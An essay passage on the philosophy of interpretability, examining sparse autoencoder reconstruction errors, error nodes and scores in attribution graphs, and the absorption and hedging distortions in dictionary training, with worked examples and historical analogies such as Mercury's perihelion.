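In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (2024), Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For comparison, he replaced each activation with a random point at the same distance from it as the reconstruction. If only the size of the error mattered, the two replacements would change the predictions about equally. The reconstruction changed them roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, depending on the layer, and shrinkage didn't explain the difference.

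Gurnee's main measure of change was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which compares two sets of probabilities and is zero only when they are identical. With two possible tokens, it is

KL = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where p is the first token's probability in the original network and q its probability after the replacement. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.7, KL is 0.116 and the first token is still the more likely one. If it falls from 0.52 to 0.48, KL is only 0.003, but the other token is now ahead. A high average KL therefore doesn't show that the error makes a difference to a particular behaviour, and a low one doesn't show that it makes none.

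In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim questioned the comparison with random points. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, whereas a purely random error is spread evenly over all of them. When Lee and Heimersheim used a baseline that accounts for this, SAE errors no longer looked unusually damaging.

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of baseline could matter. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions. Suppose that the later layers are equally sensitive to 192 of them and unaffected by the rest, and that real activations vary only within those 192. On average, a random error has a quarter of its squared length in those 192 dimensions. An SAE's error lies entirely within them, because the activations vary only there. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so the SAE's error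 increases KL four times as much as a random error of the same length. A ratio like Gurnee's can therefore arise even if SAEs don't tend to lose especially important information.

This is a good reply to the charge that SAE errors are pathological, but it doesn't help the minimalist reading much. By Strevens's test, the error matters if removing it changes the network's behaviour, even if some other error would have done as much damage. The comparison with random points is therefore better evidence about what is wrong with SAE training than about whether the error matters.

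In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks, Can Rager and colleagues came closer to testing elimination on a specific behaviour. They studied how small language models choose the right verb form, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". They treated latents and errors as separate parts of the network, kept a small set of them, and set the rest to their average values. In Pythia-70M, keeping about 100 parts preserved most of the model's preference for the correct verb, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to preserve half of it. But the 100 parts could include errors. When the researchers removed all the errors in the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer, the model's performance dropped sharply. It dropped less when they removed only the errors inside attention and MLP components, which read from that stream and add to it.

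The latents in these circuits clearly matter for grammar, and a small number of them account for much of the behaviour. But the errors in the residual stream matter too, so the minimalist defence fails for this behaviour and these SAEs. It might still hold for a better dictionary, since what is missing from one dictionary could be a latent in another. Deleting so many errors together may also push the network into a state it never reaches on ordinary text, so some of the damage could come from that unusual state rather than from the loss of information.

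Replacing more of the network makes the map rule harder to satisfy. GPT-4 became much worse at predicting text when researchers substituted SAE reconstructions at just one layer. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced all the MLP components of a language model with transcoders, leaving the attention components in place. The new model's top choice for the next token matched the original's in about half of cases. That is better than it seems beside LIME's figures, because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, while a system that approves or rejects loans has two options. But the match rate is still too low to support the claim that the transcoders contain everything that determines the next token.

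The minimalist reading works better for narrow behaviours. In the weekday experiment by Engels and colleagues, replacing only the activation's position on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, at least in early layers. Nearly everything that distinguished one day from another was therefore in two dimensions, and the rest of the activation made little difference to the answer. A claim that linear features capture what makes a difference is therefore best made for one behaviour at a time, with the test reported alongside it.

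### Distortions inside the latents

So far, we have assumed that a dictionary is false only in what it leaves out. But Rice argues that many successful models distort even the difference-makers, and doubts that we can separate a model's accurate parts from its inaccurate ones.

One of his examples concerns eiders, sea ducks that spend the Arctic winter diving for mussels. They dive most at the start and end of the tidal cycle, when strong currents make diving least profitable. Heath and colleagues (2010) explained this with a model that divides a 372-minute cycle into one-minute steps and finds the schedule that gives a duck the most energy overall. The model includes digestion time, so diving only in the most profitable minutes is not the best schedule. Its prediction fits the observed behaviour well.

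The explanation is that natural selection favoured efficient ducks. But the models behind this kind of explanation typically assume an infinite population, asexual reproduction, offspring identical to their parents, and selection pressures that never change. No real population evolves like that, so the model distorts natural selection itself, which is supposed to be the difference-maker. Biologists can't remove these assumptions because the mathematics depends on them.

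Although an SAE splits any activation exactly into a reconstruction and an error, this split doesn't avoid the problem. The error can include part of a feature that the dictionary contains, for example because of shrinkage. If deleting the error changes the network's behaviour, the cause could be the loss of that part rather than the loss of a feature that the dictionary lacks.

A false description can also pass the test. A dictionary that covers a circle with 100 directions would usually pass because its error is so small, though it describes one circular feature as 100 separate ones. A dictionary that catalogues activations would pass perfectly on the texts it was built from, though it isn't general at all. To rule out such cases, we need the other half of Strevens's procedure, which is to find the most general model that still yields the behaviour.

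Despite his objection, Rice thinks that scientists can justify distorted models by the explanations they make possible, especially of what would happen if conditions were different. The eider model, for example, shows how the best diving schedule depends on the time needed for digestion. Researchers could justify a dictionary in the same way if they could use it to predict what a network would do with a latent turned up or down, even if no latent matched a feature exactly.

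Researchers have often changed a network's behaviour by altering latents. These experiments are evidence that the latents make a difference, but they usually don't show that the error has no effect. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for example, Templeton and colleagues changed the strength of a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet's reconstructed activation, then added the original error back before running the later layers. When they turned a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge up to ten times its usual maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. Because the error was still present, it could have contributed to the rest of the model's output.

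## What do error nodes in attribution graphs record?

Adding the error back, as in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, keeps the rest of the network running normally but doesn't show how much the output depends on the error. An attribution graph, which is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one token on one prompt, also keeps the error but represents it as separate nodes. The other nodes stand for input tokens, active latents and possible output tokens, and arrows show how much each node contributed to later ones.

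### Building the graph

Ameisen and colleagues build these graphs from cross-layer transcoders, which they substitute for a language model's MLPs, the components that process information at each token position. Each transcoder latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. A latent at layer 3 can therefore contribute directly to the MLP output at layer 10, whereas per-layer transcoders would need a chain of similar latents to pass the information along. The largest versions had 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

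A network that runs on these predictions is called a replacement model. Its errors compound, because a wrong output at one layer gives the next layer an input that the original network would not have produced. The replacement therefore matched the research model's top token about half the time, even though the average normalized reconstruction error was only about 11.5 per cent. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded easy ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59 per cent agreement for GPT-2 small, though not necessarily on comparable text.

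To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model so that it reproduces the original exactly:

1. They run the original network and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and its normalization denominators, the numbers by which the network divides activations to keep their size under control.
2. They replace each MLP output with the transcoder's prediction plus the difference between the two, which they store as a constant.
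3. They freeze the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values.

The result is the local replacement model. Its only nonlinear steps are the thresholds that determine whether a latent is active, so the input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. A latent contributes its activation multiplied by a weight that is fixed for that prompt. An error node's contribution depends on the error vector's component along the later latent's input direction, after the vector has passed through the frozen network.

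The idea of giving errors their own nodes came from earlier work. Marks, Rager and colleagues included error terms in their sparse feature circuits. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) worked out the arithmetic of transcoder graphs for transcoders with no error, and suggested adding error terms to the graphs.

### A graph with five nodes

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a more direct one. To test the path through Texas, they suppressed the Texas latents in the original model and activated California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

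The real graph is too large to work through by hand, so this example uses an invented one with five nodes: the token "Dallas", an error from an early layer, two latents, and the output score for "Austin".

| Node | Contributions from earlier nodes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Latent "Texas" | 3 from "Dallas", 1 from the error | 4 |
| Latent "say Austin" | 8 from "Texas", −2 from the error | 6 |
| Output score for "Austin" | 6 from "say Austin", 1 from "Dallas", 3 from the error | 10 |

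The error node contributes to all three totals but has no inputs in the graph. In the original network, the error does have causes. If the prompt mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas, the MLP would receive a different input, and both its output and the transcoder's mistake would probably change. But researchers calculate the error by subtraction after the network has run, which gives its value but doesn't show how earlier latents produced it. Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". Researchers could use the original MLP to estimate how the error responds to small changes in the MLP's input. But the MLP is nonlinear, so those estimates wouldn't generally add up to the error, and the graph's arithmetic would no longer be exact.

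### Replacement and completeness

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. To compute them, researchers first ignore the signs of the contributions and rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. In the invented graph, the "Texas" node gets 0.75 of its input from "Dallas" and 0.25 from the error. The "say Austin" node gets 0.8 from "Texas" and 0.2 from the error, and the output gets 0.6 from "say Austin", 0.1 from "Dallas" and 0.3 from the error.

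The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that we can trace all the way back to input tokens without ending at an error. The strength of a path is the product of its steps. There are two such paths here, the shortcut with a strength of 0.1 and the path through both latents:

replacement = 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.46

The completeness score looks at each node's immediate inputs. It is the average share that doesn't come from errors, weighted by each node's influence on the output. That influence is 1 for the output itself, 0.6 for "say Austin" and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for "Texas":

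completeness = (1 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.48 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.48) = 0.74

The same graph looks three-quarters explained on the completeness score but less than half explained on the other, because completeness counts a node as partly explained when its inputs are mostly latents, even if those latents depend on errors further back.

Neither score predicts the effect of deleting the error. Without the error, "Texas" would fall to 3, but "say Austin" would stay at 6 because losing the support through "Texas" would exactly cancel losing the error's direct suppression. The output would fall from 10 to 7. The error therefore accounts for 30 per cent of the output score but 54 per cent of the influence, because the scores treat opposing effects as if they reinforced each other.

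### Scores on real prompts

For a test prompt that ends "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues give these scores:

| Dictionary, 10 million latents | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are nearly equal, so the gap in replacement scores probably comes from path length. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders. If 80 per cent of the influence bypasses error nodes at each step, about 60 per cent bypasses them over 2.3 steps. At 78 per cent per step, about 40 per cent does over 3.7 steps. These figures are close to the replacement scores in the table, even though the path lengths come from a different prompt.

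These scores are for full graphs, which can have millions of arrows. Researchers prune the graphs before reading them, typically removing about nine-tenths of the nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues then count the removed nodes as errors. On a prompt about an acronym, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55. A pruned graph therefore shows less of the computation than the full graph's score suggests.

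Even a high score doesn't guarantee that a graph will be informative. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They drew their published case studies from that quarter, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

In 2026, researchers extended the method to longer texts and other kinds of model. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) builds graphs whose latents describe whole turns of a conversation instead of single tokens. On 300 conversations, latents trained for this purpose scored better than per-token latents averaged afterwards. Both scores rose with the length of the conversation, but the paper leaves the cause open. Longer conversations may spread the computation over more latents, in which case the higher scores needn't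 mean that the dictionary is more accurate. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an open library for training cross-layer transcoders and building graphs from them.

The scores are comparable only between graphs that use the same definitions. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), for example, gives credit only to latents that its method has grouped under a shared concept. A graph can also avoid error nodes. *ADAG* (2026) uses the network's own MLP neurons as nodes, so there is no reconstruction and hence no error. But neurons are often polysemantic, which is why researchers turned to dictionaries, so a graph without error nodes can still be harder to understand.

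### Mercury's 43 arcseconds

Astronomers have often learned more from the difference between an idealized calculation and an observation than they would have from agreement. In *Closing the Loop*, the philosopher George Smith describes how this worked in research on gravity. Around 1680, Isaac Newton knew of seven methods for calculating the planets' orbits, all accurate to within roughly five arcminutes, or a sixth of the width of the full Moon. Astronomers couldn't choose among them by accuracy alone.

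Newton's theory of gravity gave astronomers a reason to care about the remaining errors. In that theory, a planet attracted only by the Sun would move in a perfect ellipse. Real planets also attract each other, and Newton realized that none of them follows exactly the same path twice. The ellipse is an idealization, and any departure from it must have a cause that the idealized case leaves out. Luo and Chua call this Newtonian idealization and list it separately from McMullin's Galilean idealization.

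On Smith's account, astronomers who compared their calculations with observations took the theory of gravity for granted and mainly asked what other forces were at work. They avoided circularity by requiring any proposed source of a force to have other effects that someone could check. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers inferred the position of an unknown planet, and in 1846 they saw Neptune there through a telescope. They then added Neptune to the calculation, found smaller discrepancies, and repeated the process.

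No such source was found for Mercury. Its elliptical orbit slowly rotates, by about 575 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 of these, leaving 43 unexplained. Urbain Le Verrier, whose calculations had led to the discovery of Neptune, suggested in 1859 that unseen matter lay between Mercury and the Sun, but nobody could confirm it. In 1915, Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the 43 arcseconds without any extra matter.

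The residual in this case revealed a fault in the theory used to measure it. But Smith points out that the previously identified sources and their effects survived the change to Einstein's theory. Neptune, for example, still pulls on Uranus. He thinks these sources and effects have the strongest claim to count as knowledge.

### Have researchers used error nodes as evidence?

So far, researchers have mostly recorded error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues used the scores to compare dictionaries and to flag prompts on which their method works badly. One such prompt, written with scrambled spelling and capitalization, asked for a malicious macro, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal latents. They suggest that the transcoder did badly because the text was so unlike its usual input.

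A researcher could look for the source of the errors, as an astronomer in Le Verrier's position would, by collecting the errors that feed the refusal latents on many scrambled requests and checking whether they share a direction. If they do, that direction is a candidate for a missing latent. Further tests could check, for example, whether it predicts which new scrambled requests the model refuses, and whether changing it in the original network changes the refusals. The researcher could then add it to the dictionary, recalculate the errors and repeat the search. The work on the dark matter of SAEs found patterns in the errors but didn't identify what was missing.

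The search would be harder than it was for astronomers, because no theory of neural networks specifies what the error would be if the dictionary contained every feature. Newton's theory implied that the discrepancy would vanish once astronomers included every force. A transcoder with a latent for every feature could still make errors, for example because of shrinkage, so a large error might not mean that a latent is missing. As with Mercury, the underlying picture could also be wrong, for instance because the network represents something on a curve.

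The correction in a local replacement model also differs from the 43 arcseconds because researchers recalculate it for every prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the local model matches the original only on the input they built it for. An astronomer could likewise have made a table of Mercury's past positions exact by adding whatever number was needed on each date, but these additions wouldn't have helped predict the next position. The 43 arcseconds were useful because the same figure applied to every century. Researchers would need to find something equally stable in the errors across prompts before they could test a theory against it.

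### What error nodes don't record

An error node records the difference between an MLP's output and the transcoder's prediction. It can't show mistakes elsewhere in the explanation.

The local replacement model freezes attention by copying the original attention patterns exactly, so these patterns produce no error, but the graph doesn't explain them either. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it, which is that the earlier "Sally" also followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In such cases, a graph could have a replacement score of 1 and still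 omit the most interesting step.

Some versions of the method leave more out of the graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to image-generating diffusion models and has error nodes only for the MLPs. It combines its attention reconstruction terms with various constants into a single number and excludes it from the graph.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for familiar names suppress a group of latents for being unable to answer. We need to know about this suppression to explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan. But an attribution graph contains only active latents, so it omits the suppressed group, and this omission adds nothing to the error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed group by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

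A wrong label on a latent doesn't change the arithmetic of the graph, so error nodes don't record it. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they first thought one latent represented sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9. They discovered the mistake only because they could run the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and no such complete list of cases exists for a latent labelled "harmful request".

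A transcoder can produce the right output by the wrong mechanism, and error nodes don't record this. Suppose an MLP doubles its first input and ignores its second, and the two inputs are always equal in the training text. A transcoder that doubles the second input instead will have no error on that text. The graph will then contain an arrow from the wrong input and no error node. We would notice the mistake only by changing one input without the other.

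In experiments of this kind, Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of making the same change in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The differences grew considerably over further layers, and the largest dictionaries did slightly worse than smaller ones, although they reconstructed the MLP outputs better. But a latent's influence on another latent in the graph predicted fairly well what happened when the researchers removed the first latent from the original network, with a rank correlation of 0.72 across 20 prompts.

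Goodfire tested the method on a mechanism that researchers had already studied. GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and researchers had found neurons that favour years later than the one in the prompt. Goodfire's transcoder also had latents that favour large numbers, but some did so almost regardless of the starting year. One favoured 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another contributed only for starting years from 1706 to 1714. Many narrow latents may together have the same effect as a few neurons, or the transcoder may compute the answer differently. Goodfire measured each latent's effect in isolation, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

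A network's mistakes are a further test, because two mechanisms that produce the same correct answers may make different mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) applied this test to circuits made of whole network components. On a task where the model must work out which of two people receives something, one circuit agreed with the model on 98.7 per cent of the cases the model got right but only 9.3 per cent of those it got wrong. When half the examples used to build the circuit were mistakes, agreement rose to 44.2 per cent on the cases the model got wrong and fell to 91.4 per cent on those it got right. Ameisen and colleagues measured their 50 per cent match only on tokens that the original model predicted correctly, so it doesn't show whether a cross-layer transcoder reproduces the model's mistakes.

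## Which distortions does the training of the dictionary itself introduce?

Even if a network's activations were exact sums of a few fixed directions, an SAE trained on them could learn the wrong directions. Training rewards a small reconstruction error and few active latents, and a dictionary can sometimes do better on these measures by misrepresenting the features. Researchers have studied two such distortions, absorption and hedging, mostly with artificial data for which they know the true features. Absorption can occur without any reconstruction error, so it can be completely absent from an attribution graph's error nodes.

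### Absorption

Absorption can occur when one feature implies another. The word "short" starts with S, so if a network has a feature for "short" and another for starting with S, the second is active whenever the first is. If their directions are at right angles and have length 1, and we ignore everything else in the activation, the activation at the word "short" is the sum of the two directions.

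An SAE with one latent for each feature needs both latents at strength 1 to reconstruct the activation at "short", and the L1 penalty is proportional to their total, 2. If the "short" latent instead pointed halfway between the two directions, it would reconstruct the same activation by itself at a strength of √2, or about 1.41, and the "starts with S" latent could stay off. That latent's encoder only has to subtract the reading for "short" from the reading for S, which gives 1 at "snake" and 0 at "short".

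The penalty also falls at every step on the way to a full merger:

| Share of the S direction that the "short" latent takes over | Strength of "starts with S" | Strength of "short" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Half | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| All | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The reconstruction is exact in every row, so the loss does not penalize the merger. The resulting latent seems to represent starting with S but, for no apparent reason, does not activate on "short".

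In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues proved a version of this result in which directions can have any length, so the total falls from 2 to 1. They also trained SAEs on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only together with another, the SAE merged the two as in the last row of the table.

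A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but merging two latents still improves its reconstruction, because it frees one of the k places for another latent. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a variant, the BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest encoder outputs across a whole batch of activations, so that k is the average number of latents kept per activation.

Absorption can also be partial. A merged latent fixes the ratio between the two features, so if the general feature varies in strength, the SAE needs the general latent for small corrections. In one experiment, the general latent activated at only 0.22 when both features were at full strength, and it switched off when the general feature fell to 0.75. Someone reading the general latent would have thought the general feature was faint or absent.

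Sparsity can even favour merging features that don't imply each other. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes how an SAE may learn a latent for "red triangle" although the network represents colour and shape separately. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 latents if they are separate, but 100 if every combination has its own. Large dictionaries have more room for such combinations.

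### The first letter of "short"

To look for absorption in a real network, Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, to give the first letters of words. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the word and found the SAE latent most similar to the probe. They tested public SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and none matched the probes' accuracy.

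One SAE had a latent that responded to most words starting with S, scoring 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. But it was inactive on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a dot product of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly. It therefore added about as much of the S direction as the S latent did on other words.

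The researchers then switched off the latents active at "short" one at a time. Switching off the "short" latent lowered the model's score for the correct letter, relative to its average score for the wrong letters, by more than 6. Switching off any other latent changed this difference by less than 0.5. When they removed the S probe's direction from the "short" latent before switching it off, the effect was no longer significant. The network therefore uses the information that "short" starts with S, but the SAE puts that information in a latent that seems to be about something else.

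To measure how common this is, the researchers looked for words whose first letter the probe got right but for which all of the SAE's latents for that letter were off. They counted such a word as a case of absorption only if one other latent clearly had the largest effect on the answer and had a direction slightly similar to the probe's. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in dictionaries that were larger or had fewer active latents. Bussmann and colleagues later reported an absorption rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE with an average of 40 active latents.

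That figure is probably too low, because the test doesn't count partial absorption or cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction. The test also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has copied the first letter to the position where the model answers. But spelling may be an especially bad case, since every word is a specific feature that implies a first letter. The rate for other kinds of feature could be quite different.

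### Hedging

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a distortion that occurs when a dictionary has too few latents. Suppose that feature 2 occurs in 30 per cent of the cases where feature 1 does, and never without it. The directions d₁ and d₂ are again at right angles with length 1, but the SAE has only one latent.

If the latent adds exactly d₁ whenever feature 1 is active, the reconstruction is perfect in 70 per cent of cases and misses all of d₂ in the other 30 per cent. The mean squared error over these cases is 0.30. If the latent instead adds d₁ + a·d₂, then

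mean squared error = 0.7·a² + 0.3·(1 − a)²

This is smallest at a = 0.3, where it is 0.21. The best latent always includes the average amount of feature 2, even though that amount is never correct.

This calculation keeps the latent's strength at 1. If the strength can vary, the latent can reduce the error slightly, to 0.19, by pointing about 20 degrees from d₁ towards d₂ and activating more strongly when both features are present.

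Sparsity plays no part in either calculation. Chanin and colleagues attribute hedging to the reconstruction term of the loss, and their experiments support this. Raising the L1 penalty didn't prevent hedging when feature 2 occurred only with feature 1, because mixing in some of feature 2 didn't make the latent active more often. When feature 2 could also occur alone, a high penalty did prevent hedging, because a mixed latent would also have been active on the inputs that contained only feature 2. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of feature 2, and raising the penalty again didn't prevent hedging.

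A second latent solves the problem when the features are merely correlated. If one implies the other, however, it replaces hedging with absorption.

Nobody knows how many features a large language model has, so researchers must test for hedging indirectly. Chanin and colleagues took trained SAEs and continued training each one with and without 64 added latents. If the old latents contained parts of missing features, adding new latents should remove those parts from the old ones. The old latents' directions did move along those of the new latents by more than chance would explain, at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536 latents. They moved much more in dictionaries of about 4,000 latents or fewer.

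In another trial, they added a single latent, which came to respond to style sheets in web page code. The old latent that lost the most to it responded to "rel", a piece of code that web pages use mainly to link to style sheets.

A dictionary may also have fewer working latents than its size suggests. Barez and colleagues report that 10 to 50 per cent of the latents in a poorly tuned SAE can be dead, meaning they are almost never active.

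### How many latents should be active?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that there is a correct value for the average number of active latents, and that most SAEs are below it. Researchers usually treat this number as a free choice, where using more latents reduces the error.

Too few active latents cause mixing because mixing can lower the reconstruction error. Suppose that features 1 and 2 each occur alone on 30 per cent of inputs and together on another 30 per cent, and that the SAE has a latent for each but can use only one at a time. With the correct directions, it omits one feature whenever both are present, so the mean squared error is 0.30. If the first latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it reconstructs the pair exactly. The only error is then a squared error of 0.5 when feature 1 occurs alone, so the mean falls to 0.15.

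Even a slight tilt reduces the average squared error. Turning the first latent by 1 degree raises the error by 0.0003 when feature 1 is alone but lowers it by 0.035 when both features are present. Training will therefore move an SAE away from the correct directions even if it starts with them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove this for two features and observed it in an experiment with five.

In a larger experiment with 50 correlated features, 11 were active on average. An SAE with 11 active latents learned every feature. With 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed several features. With 5, every latent was wrong to some degree, yet the SAE's mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true directions that was also limited to 5 active latents. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting their error against the number of active latents, and here such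 a plot would have made the wrong dictionary look better.

The mixing includes negative amounts of features that rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of the Harry Potter feature. Turning this latent up to make a model write French poems would also push the activation in a direction that might not represent anything in the network.

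In Gemma-2-2B and a small Llama model, SAEs with about 200 active latents did best on a benchmark of more than 100 detection tasks. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents. But in the spelling experiments, the best first-letter latents came from SAEs with 25 to 100 active latents, and the best number differed from letter to letter. The SAEs and tasks differed, so the results don't directly conflict, but they suggest that no single number of active latents suits every feature.

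The right number of active latents also depends on the size of the dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for their 50 features, the best average number of active latents fell from 11 to about 7.6, because the SAE could represent only the more common half of the features. They recommend checking how much the dictionary's directions overlap, since latents that mix features tend to share components. In the artificial data, the overlap was smallest at the correct number of active latents. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, it hardly changed over a wide range, so the check is better at ruling out bad choices than at finding the best one.

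### Remedies that trade one distortion for another

The simplest remedies pull in different directions, because absorption gets worse as a dictionary grows and hedging gets worse as it shrinks.

| Change | Absorption | Hedging | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger dictionary | More | Less | More latents to interpret |
| More active latents | Less | Slightly less, if very few were active before | Other kinds of mixing if the number is too high |
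| Nested dictionaries (Matryoshka SAEs) | Much less | More | Slightly larger error and slower training |

A Matryoshka SAE contains smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and each is trained to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. Suppose the smallest dictionary has the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. If the S latent stays off at "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If the S latent is on, the error is 1. Leaving the S latent off therefore increases the loss, unless the L1 penalty is very high.

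Bussmann and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B with five nested dictionaries, ranging from 2,048 to 65,536 latents. With 40 active latents, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. It explained 70 per cent of the variance, compared with 72 per cent for the BatchTopK SAE, and took about 50 per cent longer to train. If we judged the two by reconstruction alone, we would choose the BatchTopK SAE, even though its absorption rate was about ten times as high.

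Hedging is worst in the small inner dictionaries. If a dictionary has an S latent but no "short" latent, the S latent can reduce its error by including a little of "short". Chanin and colleagues therefore suggest giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. Hedging adds some of the specific features to the general latent's encoder direction and absorption subtracts some, so the two effects can cancel at the right weight. In a test with one general and three specific artificial features, a weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect result.

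On Gemma-2-2B, the best setting gave each inner dictionary about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one. It did better than both ordinary and unweighted Matryoshka SAEs on several measures. A test of removing spurious correlations favoured higher weights, and Chanin and colleagues don't fully understand why. The weighting balances the two distortions without removing either, and the researchers don't expect one weight to balance them for every feature.

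A more radical remedy, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2026 and Barez and colleagues describe, is to fine-tune the language model together with its SAE and train the dictionary's directions to be at right angles to each other. This makes it easier to recover a unique set of features. It should also discourage absorption, since a fully merged "short" latent has a dot product of 0.71 with the S latent, but Barez and colleagues don't report a test of this.

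However, the SAE then describes the fine-tuned network, which may represent things differently from the original. A physicist who polished a slope until the frictionless model fitted would learn little about the rough slope. The method makes more sense for a developer who intends to use the fine-tuned network than for someone who wants to understand an existing one.

### Idealization or artefact?

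Weisberg defines idealization as intentional, so absorption would count as an artefact, which is a product of the method that looks like a property of the thing under study. A physicist who ignores friction knowingly makes a false assumption, can state it as μ = 0, and knows how to put friction back, whereas nobody chose to make the S latent skip "short". Without the spelling experiments, this gap would have looked like evidence that the network doesn't treat "short" as a word starting with S. Bussmann and colleagues also call such problems "artifacts of myopic training objectives".

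Absorption is arguably an idealization, because researchers choose the sparsity penalty and now know that it causes gaps. Someone who trains an ordinary SAE today and accepts the gaps because the latents are still useful is much like an engineer who uses Newton's mechanics to design a bridge. Idealized models also have many consequences that nobody chose, such as the zero drag in d'Alembert's paradox.

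D'Alembert's result suggests a way to combine the two answers. Zero drag is an artefact of idealizing a fluid as frictionless, and absorption is likewise an artefact of the sparsity idealization. The gaps that absorption leaves fail Earman's test, as zero drag does, because a nested dictionary trained on the same network removes most of them. Hedging is an artefact of a different assumption, that the dictionary is large enough to hold every feature.

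The comparison with Prandtl's theory fails on the question of where the artefact will appear. Engineers could use that theory to tell which calculations they could still trust. The arithmetic of absorption predicts that general latents will have gaps, but where they occur depends on which specific latents the SAE happens to learn. Researchers found the gap at "short" with a probe, which they could train only because they already knew the first letter of every word.

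A researcher who found all the gaps could describe the latent accurately, if awkwardly, as "starts with S, except for these words", and that description would not be an idealization. A researcher who says that the latent represents words starting with S without ever having looked for gaps is mistaken. Researchers are idealizing only if they know roughly how often the description "starts with S" fails and use it anyway for a purpose that can tolerate the failures. This is easier to defend when the absorption rate is 0.05 than when it is 0.49.

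## Do sparse dictionaries describe the data or the network's computation?

An SAE free of absorption and hedging could still reveal little about how the network works. Researchers train it on activations, which depend both on the text the network reads and on what the network does with that text. Some patterns in the activations come straight from the text, and the network may never use them. Ordinary SAE training doesn't separate these from the patterns the network does use, so a dictionary could be a good idealization of the data but a poor one of the network's computation.

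### Clusters survive a random map

Suppose that we describe each of six words with three numbers, so that animals, foods and months form three clusters. We then map the three numbers (x, y, z) to two, using random coefficients:

(0.9x − 0.7y + 0.1z, 0.3x + 0.6y − 1.1z)

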